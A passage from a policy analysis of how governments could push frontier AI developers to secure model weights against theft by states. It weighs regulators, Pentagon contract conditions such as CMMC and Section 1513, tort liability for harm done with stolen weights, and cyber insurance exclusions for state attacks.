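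Amodei's answer, as thezvi summarises it, is that the United States can hold China back in other ways, such as export controls on chips, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument is more convincing for a delay of weeks than for SL5's permanent restrictions. But any part of the lead that a state can steal is worth little, so the comparison should be between slower progress that preserves the lead and faster progress that may not.

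### Whether regulators could do the job

A regulator needs enough skilled people, and past American regulators have often lacked them. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of federal investigators enforcing privacy rules for health records fell by 30 percent, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. The government went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and its legal authority over those plants then expired in 2023.

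The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in a proposal for CAISI to test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing and tools. A security inspection with a deadline would have the same problem.

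An AI regulator, however, would have only about five leading American developers to inspect, far fewer companies than the health regulator had. It could borrow specialists from the NSA and get to know each company well. RAND's 262 controls would also give inspectors a detailed starting point for SL3. For SL5, inspectors could check that a developer had built an isolated network and vetted its staff, but they would have no working example at a frontier developer for comparison.

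## Security conditions in government contracts

A government can demand better security without a new law by refusing to buy AI from developers that fall below a set standard. This would create demand that the market lacks, because private customers have little reason to pay for protection against foreign spies. The American government has set such conditions for defence contractors for about a decade, mostly to address ordinary security failings, and has struggled to find out whether the contractors comply.

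### RAND's authorisation for federal use

The RAND report on AI governance includes a detailed version of the idea, called SecureAI. Mitch and colleagues propose that the White House budget office set the policy and put it into federal purchasing rules. FedRAMP, which already approves cloud services for government agencies, would run SecureAI. A developer would submit a security plan, and an accredited outside firm would test its defences. Approval might last two years, with a new assessment after any major change to the model, and FedRAMP could suspend or revoke it.

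The required security level would depend on the government data the model handles. Personnel records would require SL1 to SL3, law enforcement or infrastructure data would require SL4, and Secret or Top Secret material would require SL5.

RAND designed these tiers mainly to prevent tampering with models that officials rely on, and they are better suited to that than to preventing theft. A foreign state wants a model's weights because of what the model can do, regardless of what data an agency gives it. Under these tiers, a developer that sold its best model only to personnel departments would never need more than SL3.

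A bigger weakness is that developers can decline to sell to the government. If the security conditions are too strict, agencies may lose access to the best models. Contractors can also decline classified work, and some that don't depend on government business do.

Developers can also sell to the government without securing the systems where they build their models. Federal agencies already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services, and Mitch and colleagues note that this route doesn't require the full set of controls in the developers' own environments.

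Agencies don't always follow such rules either. When FedRAMP was slow to approve new cloud providers, some agencies used uncertified services.

### Taking the contractor's word

Companies that work for the Pentagon often hold engineering drawings and other information that is sensitive but not classified. Clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's purchasing rules requires them to protect it by meeting the 110 requirements in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's SP 800-171. The requirements include multifactor authentication, limits on who can open which files, and prompt repair of known flaws. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply.

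For years the Pentagon mostly relied on self-attestation, a company's own statement that it meets a standard, with no outside check. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they didn't consistently meet security requirements. According to Mitch and colleagues, the failures included missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. Health regulators also relied on self-assessments at first, and found widespread violations once they began auditing companies without waiting for a complaint.

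Since late 2020, contractors have also had to report a security score to the Pentagon. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and it loses one or more points for each requirement it misses, so the score can be negative.

A company that lies about its security to get paid can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had reported a security score of 104, but a consultant later put the true figure at −142. Raytheon and the buyer of one of its businesses paid $8.4 million the same year in another cybersecurity case.

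The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a larger settlement, with the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that consultants told the companies in 2018 that they lacked dozens of required controls, which would have given them a score of −59. By September 2024 the score would have risen only to 21. The companies didn't admit liability, and the government's case didn't depend on any break-in. The companies' former director of cybersecurity, who brought the lawsuit, will receive $2.35 million.

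Penalties of this size deter fraud only if the government catches enough of it. If compliance costs $2 million and a company caught lying pays $13 million, lying is cheaper on average when the chance of getting caught is below about 15 percent. In the ILC case, it took an insider to bring the lawsuit, and the settlement came almost nine years after the alleged violations began.

Honest contractors also had to charge more to cover the cost of compliance, while a dishonest competitor could claim the same security and bid lower. The Pentagon required security but couldn't tell which contractors provided it, so it faced the same lemons problem as private buyers of AI.

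### Three levels and outside assessors

The Pentagon's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors meet the requirements they already have. It has three levels.

| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company itself or an outside assessor, every three years |
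| 3 | Sensitive unclassified information in the most critical programmes | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

Brillient (2026), a contractor that announced its Level 2 certificate in November, says an outside assessor verified all 110 controls. The company must confirm each year that it still complies.

CMMC grew out of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, but the Pentagon did not begin putting it into contracts until 10 November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessments. In the second phase, due on 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed an outside assessor to qualify for Level 2 work.

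Phase 2 of the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program didn't begin. On 13 July, Wakeman (2026) reported that the Pentagon would keep self-assessments but drop the planned outside certification (*Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). On 3 September, the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts and new ones under negotiation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

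The Pentagon blamed the cost, citing Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The two groups may differ in other ways, but if the figures are roughly right, about two-thirds of the cost remains without an outside assessment. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the head of a five-person firm who faced a bill of almost $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay the assessor and fix any problems.

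There were also too few assessors. The Pentagon expected roughly 80,000 companies to need outside assessments, but fewer than 100 firms were authorised to carry them out when the first phase began. Even over three years, each firm would have had to assess more than 250 companies a year.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave another reason for reform. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September, because an assessment describes a company at only one point in time. That is a fair criticism of assessments done every three years. However, SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now relies on self-assessments and some government-led evaluations. Self-assessments have the same limitation and are less credible.

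Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force reviewing the programme had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. The pause was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

After the government paused Phase 2 of CMMC, 78 percent of contractors in a Redspin survey said they were still working towards certification or already had Level 2, while 20 percent had paused their spending on it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells these assessments, so it has an interest in the result. Only 23 percent of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their own suppliers, so a security condition can outlast the government's enforcement of it if other buyers have adopted it.

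### Five developers instead of 80,000 contractors

Much of what went wrong with CMMC wouldn't be a problem in a scheme for frontier AI. There are so few developers to check that the government could send its own assessors, as it does for CMMC Level 3. A $600,000 bill can ruin a machine shop, but it is only 0.015% of a month's sales for a developer that sells $4 billion a month.

It would also be easier to specify what needs protecting. At the November hearing, contractors complained that officials label far too much information as sensitive, so companies have to secure whole sets of documents to protect a few details. Model weights, by contrast, are a known set of files. Research ideas are harder to define, and a contract that covered them could lead to the same problem.

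A much bigger problem is that the 110 requirements describe competent ordinary security. A developer could earn a perfect score and still have little chance against a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's list for SL3 alone is more than twice as long. CMMC Level 3 is designed with advanced attackers in mind, but it too protects unclassified information, and SL5 is far more demanding.

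Assessors would also have to keep up with changes to developers' systems. In the three years between two CMMC assessments, a developer may replace its best model many times and rebuild the systems that train it. RAND's rule of reassessing after each major change is better, but a developer that changes its systems every few weeks would be under almost permanent assessment. The government would probably need inspectors based at the company.

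The incentive to exaggerate would remain, and the False Claims Act would do less to restrain it. Damages depend on how much the government loses on the contract, so on a $200 million contract they could reach at most $600 million, before additional penalties. A dishonest developer could therefore save money by skipping a $1 billion security programme, even if it was certain to get caught. It would also risk its reputation and future contracts, but an honest developer that found the programme too expensive would not bid.

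### Section 1513

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) says the framework must become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) and the Pentagon's purchasing rules, and will bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the military.

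The section comes closer to addressing theft by states than the older contractor rules do. It lists model weights, source code and the methods used to develop a model among the things to protect. It also directs the Pentagon to focus on highly capable systems that would most interest attackers, and to set requirements in line with those for national security systems. Because the section covers development, the Pentagon could use it to regulate the environment where a model is trained as well as the copy of the model that soldiers use.

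The act's effect depends on the requirements the Pentagon writes. Officials must weigh the benefits of each new requirement against the harm of slowing AI down. The act sets no deadline for the framework and calls only for a plan with milestones and a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026.

Less than a month after that date, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments in CMMC, the programme that is supposed to enforce the new rules. The Pentagon could still create separate security checks for AI developers, which would be practical because there are few of them. But CMMC took almost six years to go from an act of Congress to contracts. A similar delay would put AI security conditions into contracts in late 2031, long after the SL5 task force hopes developers will be able to reach SL5.

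The Pentagon also wants to buy quickly. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* describes a September 2026 memo that tells officials to buy "faster, simpler, and more competitively" and to reduce special burdens on commercial suppliers. The memo is about accounting and audits, not cybersecurity, but a demanding security review would conflict with the same policy. A House Armed Services Committee draft of next year's defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

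Officials who need the most capable model will find it hard to reject that model over its developer's security. Their threat to buy elsewhere is believable only if another developer has a comparable model and better security.

### How much is a Pentagon contract worth?

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so even the full amount, spread over two years, was only about 0.7 percent of annual revenue.

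The $1 billion programme in the earlier examples would save the developer $360 million in expected losses from theft, so contracts would have to bring in another $640 million in profit before the developer chose to buy it. If the developer keeps 30 cents of each dollar of government sales as profit, that would take about $2.1 billion in contracts, more than ten times the value of Anthropic's agreement.

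The sum would be larger if a less secure rival took the developer's other customers. In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, a developer would choose security regardless of its rival's choice only if the reward were more than two and a half times the cost of security. For a $1 billion programme, that means more than $2.5 billion in profit from contracts. If SL5 cost $16 billion a year, the developer would need over $50 billion a year in government sales, more than its current revenue from all customers.

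A contract of this size could still pay for smaller improvements. For a $60 million profit, a developer near SL3 might complete the remaining controls or accept regular government testing. The government could also increase its influence by applying the same condition across every agency, or by requiring its large contractors to use only approved models. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's rules to influence security standards well beyond the defence industry, because the Pentagon buys so much.

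### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over how its models could be used, not over security. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop defence contractors from using a company's products in their military work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

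The threat therefore put at risk both the $200 million and Anthropic's sales to companies that work for the military. Anthropic still refused. Its objection to the Pentagon's terms was moral, so it might have agreed if the Pentagon had demanded expensive security instead. But its refusal shows that a developer can be willing to lose a contract over a condition it objects to, which could include a security requirement.

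The dispute also gives developers a reason to be wary of security conditions. The government used a power meant to protect its supply chain in an argument about how it could use a model, though nobody had claimed that Anthropic guarded its weights worse than its rivals. Spending $1 billion to qualify for government work is riskier if a developer could lose that work in a similar argument. The developer might also hesitate to let the same department inspect its most sensitive systems.

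Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the Pentagon to publish its security standard, let independent assessors decide who meets it, and allow companies to appeal. It could also guarantee that a developer won't lose its security approval over an unrelated disagreement. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, so a developer might keep its approval but have no contract to cover the cost of maintaining it.

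## Liability for harm done with stolen weights

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wrongly harmed them. It applies to every developer, while a contract condition affects only those that want the government's business. If people harmed with a stolen model could recover their losses from its developer, the developer would have to count those losses when it set its security budget.

### Making the developer pay

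In the terms used earlier, liability moves some of the external harm *E* into the private loss *L*. It doesn't have to move all of it. Take the $1 billion programme that lowers the chance of theft by 18 percentage points, where a theft costs the developer $2 billion and outsiders $20 billion. If the developer expects to pay a share *s* of the outsiders' losses, it buys the programme when

0.18 × (2 + 20*s*) > 1,

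which means when *s* is above about 18 percent. If the victims had a one-in-five chance of winning full damages, the developer would still buy it.

Under liability, a court can assess the harm after it happens instead of estimating it in advance, as a regulator must. The developer, which knows its own systems best, decides how to reduce the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability to regulation because it directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Liability is also less likely to require too much security. In the earlier example where SL5 costs more than it saves, the developer would risk paying damages rather than buy SL5.

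### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. To decide what care was reasonable, American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand wrote this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), and his formula is close to the inequality *c* < *d* × (*L* + *E*). Under strict liability, the developer pays no matter how careful it was.

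If courts made no mistakes, the developer in the example would buy the $1 billion programme under either negligence or strict liability. A 2 percent chance of theft would remain, with an expected loss to outsiders of $400 million. Outsiders would bear that loss under negligence, and the developer would bear it under strict liability.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability partly because he thinks negligence covers only how carefully a company does something, not whether it should do it at all. On this view, a developer that trained a model it couldn't protect would owe nothing if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that courts can treat the decision to go ahead as careless in itself. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful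 for anyone to use. People harmed with stolen weights could likewise argue that a careful company wouldn't have trained the model, though that case would be hard to win if the model was also very useful.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit, so it might make the model refuse useful requests. This objection is much weaker for harm done with stolen weights, because a developer can guard its weights without making the model less helpful to customers.

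American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an activity qualifies only if it is uncommon and remains highly risky even when everyone is careful. Courts have generally refused to apply this rule to companies that sell dangerous goods, such as guns.

Storing explosives is a closer comparison. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft. Alaska's Supreme Court held that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable despite the crime. But unlike those explosives, stolen weights do harm later and elsewhere. Storing dangerous models will also become less unusual as more companies develop them. Without a new statute, victims would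 probably have to prove negligence.

### Duty and breach

Suppose a foreign state steals the weights of an unreleased model and gives them to a hacking group. The group uses the model to shut down several hospitals, and some patients die. Their families can't find the hackers, and the foreign state is largely immune from civil suits, so the families sue the developer.

The families must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Under the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has this duty, and under section 19, conduct can be careless because it lets someone else do harm. Lawfare notes that developers may already be liable for negligently storing their systems, and that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk.

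Courts have disagreed about liability for unsecured guns. In *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a homeowner had a duty to secure the guns in her house, after a man with a history of violence took one and killed a police officer. In *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), North Carolina's Supreme Court rejected a claim against parents whose adult son had shot someone with their gun. The court said that owning a legal but dangerous object doesn't automatically make someone liable for another person's crime. A developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger, especially if, like Anthropic, it had warned investors that states might try to steal from it.

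The duty mainly covers physical injury and damage to property, so businesses that only lost money would usually have no claim. Courts sometimes allow claims for financial loss after data breaches. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue their employer after hackers stole their records. But the employer had required them to hand over those records, while people harmed with a stolen model may never have dealt with its developer.

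Next, the families have to show that the developer breached its duty. Having security as good as its rivals' isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though most tugs didn't carry them. Judge Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

The families could use RAND's 262 controls for SL3 as a checklist, since RAND thinks companies can implement them within a year. They could also quote Anthropic's recommendation that the industry protect its most capable future models at roughly SL4. A jury is much less likely to blame a company for lacking SL5, because no frontier developer has yet shown that it can operate at SL5.

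### Whether better security would have stopped a state

The families also have to prove that the hackers couldn't have carried out the attack without the stolen model. Since the model ran on the hackers' own computers, the developer has no record of what they did with it. Ramakrishnan describes the same difficulty with open-weight models. The hackers might have been able to carry out the attack with an open-weight model instead, especially if they attacked many months after the theft.

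Plaintiffs would find it even harder to prove that reasonable security would have prevented the theft. They normally have to show that this is more likely than not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading state would succeed 95 percent of the time against the developer's actual security and 70 percent against reasonable security. In 100 attempts, reasonable security would have prevented 25 of the 95 thefts. There is therefore about a 26 percent chance that it would have prevented this one, so the plaintiffs lose even if the developer was careless.

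A careless developer could therefore escape liability in every such case, even though better security would have spared outsiders an expected $5 billion, assuming a theft does them $20 billion of harm. The families can win only if reasonable security would have more than halved the chance of theft. The $1 billion programme easily meets this test because it would cut the chance from 20 to 2 percent, preventing nine thefts in ten. Negligence law therefore works well for thefts that ordinary care would usually prevent, but poorly for thefts by leading states.

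Weil treats the difficulty of proving causation as another reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks he underestimates how lenient courts can be about proof of causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happened, a jury could infer that the negligence caused it. In an older case, a court awarded full damages against a shipowner whose captain hadn't tried to rescue a missing sailor, though nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor. But a developer would certainly call expert witnesses who doubt that any security could stop a leading state.

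### The thief's crime

Courts were once more willing to hold that another person's deliberate crime broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Under section 34 of the Restatement, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. Lax security for model weights is careless because someone might steal and misuse them, so the theft alone shouldn't excuse the developer.

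In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), New York's highest court upheld a school's liability for harm done with stolen chemicals. Two teenagers had taken the chemicals from a poorly secured storeroom and left them outside, where an eight-year-old found them and was badly burned. The court reasoned that the purpose of securing the chemicals was to prevent such a theft.

Courts have ruled both ways on whether third parties can be liable for terrorist attacks. Federal appeals courts rejected claims against fertiliser companies over the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. But in 2003 a federal judge allowed claims against airlines and airport security companies, whose job included stopping hijackers, to go ahead over the September 11 attacks. In 2005 a jury assigned 68 percent of the fault for the 1993 bombing to the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade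 Center, and 32 percent to the terrorists. New York's highest court later overturned the verdict because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, which a private AI developer wouldn't have.

A developer is more like an airline than a fertiliser seller, because it controls access to the weights and knows that people may try to steal them. The hospital case is still weaker than the September 11 cases, because the state that stole the weights first had to give them to another group. States have good reasons to keep a powerful model away from such groups, so a court might find that the theft was foreseeable but the handover was not.

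Even if the families win, the developer may not have to pay all their losses, because some states make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury assigned the developer 30 percent of the fault and victims had an even chance of winning, the developer would expect to pay 15 percent of their losses, which is too little to make it buy the $1 billion programme.

### Losses that nobody can sue over

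If the United States loses a military or technological lead because of a theft, no individual has an injury to sue over, and strict liability wouldn't change that. If $17 billion of the $20 billion in external harm were of this kind, the developer would owe at most 15 percent of the total even if every injured person won in court, so it still wouldn't buy the security programme.

Legislators could close this gap by making a careless developer pay the government a penalty for the theft itself. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Many of the liability measures that Ramakrishnan discusses respond to harm done by chatbots. One California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but a developer whose weights had been stolen would blame the thief instead.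 The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would let people sue developers under product liability principles, but Ramakrishnan points out that product liability generally doesn't cover stolen weights, because the developer never sold or distributed them.

Recent court cases have also focused on harm caused by a company's own chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product, and the parties settled in January 2026. That ruling helps people harmed by a company's chatbot, but it would do little for people harmed by an attacker using stolen weights.

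### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion disaster. The table shows the total expected cost of each of the developer's options under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer |
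|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer chooses the basic one because it can never lose more than $5 billion.

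Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer more reason to choose the stronger programmes, because a careful company might owe nothing. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it over the basic one, paying $50 million for it and owing no damages. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. It would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than about $30 billion to lose.

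Leading developers are now worth far more than that, so this problem mainly concerns disasters that cost trillions, such as a severe pandemic. Developers may also expect the government to rescue them. After September 11, Congress limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls this kind of expectation "charity hazard". It limits what a careless company thinks it could lose.

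### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. They would owe punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that they took a risk of causing harm too large to compensate. He combines this with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

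An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for stolen weights. Suppose a developer's security leaves a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion more than the company could pay. The expected unpaid harm is $1 billion. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a smaller, related incident, a court could make the developer pay the same expected amount by awarding $20 billion in punitive damages for that incident. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster even though it couldn't pay for all the harm.

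If the smaller incident did $200 million of damage, the punitive damages would be 100 times that amount. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A statute that set the formula in advance would give companies fairer warning, but courts might still object to the amount.

Weil acknowledges that his proposal can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents. This seriously limits its use against state theft, because a state that quietly uses a stolen model for its own weapons research may never cause a smaller incident, and then there would be no lawsuit in which to award the damages.

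Companies might also prevent small incidents without reducing the chance of a disaster. A developer could spend mainly on keeping out criminals, who cause most of the incidents that lead to lawsuits, and do little about states. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen. He would therefore set damages according to how much preventing the small harm also reduces the risk of the large one. Judges would have to estimate this effect for events that had never happened.

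### Liability and disclosure

The threat of lawsuits also gives a developer a reason not to look too closely for thefts. If it keeps detailed logs and investigates every suspicious transfer, it may find the evidence that victims need. If its managers ignored a report that a state could steal the weights, it might have to pay punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive especially worrying for frontier AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks.

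Strict liability would only partly remove a developer's incentive not to investigate thefts. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to connect the attack to the stolen model, so the developer would benefit if nobody could trace the attack. Under a negligence rule, a company could at least cite its investigations as evidence of care.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could allow extra damages when a developer fails to investigate and disclose a harmful incident, or doesn't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, executives could be personally liable if their company had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used. That could change how developers compete, because a company that adopted a useful security measure would increase its rivals' legal risk as well as its own costs. But it might also make developers reluctant to tell each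 other about their defences.

Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough. He led the work on RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide to how existing law applies to developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it. In September 2024, he argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026, he thought these capabilities were emerging and that developers needed binding rules and independent supervision before any harm occurred.

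There is little direct evidence about how well liability would work. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) say it is uncertain how effective legal measures against AI catastrophes are, and they asked a panel of 24 experts to identify the most promising ones.

### Suing the victim of a crime

The developer chose to create the model, earned money from it and decided how to protect it. Some people will still think it unfair to sue a company that was the victim of a foreign intelligence service. Defending a country against other states is normally the government's job, and a company can't threaten to retaliate or station its own spies abroad. But the patients in the hospital had even less chance of preventing the attack.

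The objection is stronger against strict liability than against negligence. A negligent developer pays because it failed to take a reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, a developer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution and a state had stolen the weights anyway. The best defence of this is that someone has to bear the loss, and the developer, unlike the victims, can pass it on through its prices.

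## Cyber insurance and its exclusion of state attacks

A developer that might have to pay for harm done with stolen weights would probably want insurance. Insurance can make a company careless because the insurer covers its losses, which economists call moral hazard. But an insurer also has reason to inspect its clients, charge them more for weak security and refuse cover until they improve. If it does this well, a developer with poor defences pays higher premiums every year, even if its weights are never stolen.

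### How a premium could reward security

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chose only the basic safety programme to guard against a potential $200 billion disaster. Suppose the law required the developer to insure against the full $200 billion loss, and the insurer charged a premium exactly equal to its expected loss.

| Safety programme | Price | Premium | Total cost to developer |
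|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |

The developer now chooses the comprehensive programme, which is also best for society. It wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium covers losses it could escape through bankruptcy. Trout therefore regards compulsory insurance as the standard remedy for companies that can't pay for the harm they might do. He cites research on environmental damage in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

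This works only if the insurer can tell the four programmes apart. If it charged $2 billion whatever the developer did, the developer would save money by having no safety programme at all. Insurers try to prevent this with inspections, deductibles (the part of a loss that the client pays itself) and the right to reject claims from clients who broke the policy's terms. They sometimes pay for safety research too. American car insurers, for instance, fund an institute that develops safer technology and publishes crash ratings. But Trout notes that critics have found insurers underpricing policies to win customers, and even encouraging clients to treat safety requirements as a formality or hide information.

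### NotPetya, Merck and Mondelez

Insurers have excluded war from ordinary policies since at least the eighteenth century. In a case about the herbicide Agent Orange, a New Jersey court explained that insurers do so where "it is impossible to evaluate the risks". In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack raised the question of whether these exclusions also applied to hacking by states.

*Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, gives the fullest account. Attackers broke into a Ukrainian company that made accounting software and hid malicious code in the software's updates. Merck, an American drug company, used the software in Ukraine. On 27 June 2017 the code infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. It scrambled their data and demanded a ransom. It spread to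 at least 64 countries, including Russia.

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Most of its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for the attack. The American and British governments also blamed Russia, which denied it.

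By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still disputing roughly $699 million. They argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and didn't extend to an attack on a civilian company that sold accounting software. Courts in New Jersey interpret exclusions narrowly because insurers write them. The trial judge had said that the insurers knew about state cyberattacks and could have changed the exclusion's wording but hadn't.

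The courts never decided whether Russia was responsible, and the appeal court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. The state's supreme court was about to hear the case when Merck settled on 3 January 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports. The terms are confidential.

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich American Insurance over a $100 million claim. Mondelez said it had lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya. The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* reports that Mondelez, like Merck, was claiming on a property policy. The company sued in 2018 and settled in 2022 for an undisclosed amount, so the court did not rule on the exclusion.

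*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, criticizes the Merck decision's distinction between physical and cyber warfare as arbitrary. *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says an English court might reach a different result. But even if the decision were undisputed, it would be of little use to an AI developer, because Merck's policies covered the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data, and a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals intact.

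### The Lloyd's rules

While these cases were in court, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, decided that cyber policies needed clearer exclusions. It was mainly concerned that one state attack could hit thousands of policyholders at once. In August 2022 it told its insurers to exclude war and some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023.

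According to Simmons & Simmons, the rules require insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Insurers must also set out a robust way of deciding whether a state was responsible. In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), Lloyd's sorts the clauses in use into seven types, including a permitted type that excludes every state-backed attack.

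The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, has published four model exclusion clauses. The strictest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), excludes any loss from a state's "cyber operation", however minor. Outside war, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (January 2023) excludes a state attack only if it has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security or defence, or has such an impact on the country's functioning by disrupting essential services. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) describes No. 4 as the most commonly used. Craig Dunn of the insurance broker Aon told The Record that most insurers didn't intend to exclude attacks on a single company, such as North Korea's hack of Sony in 2014.

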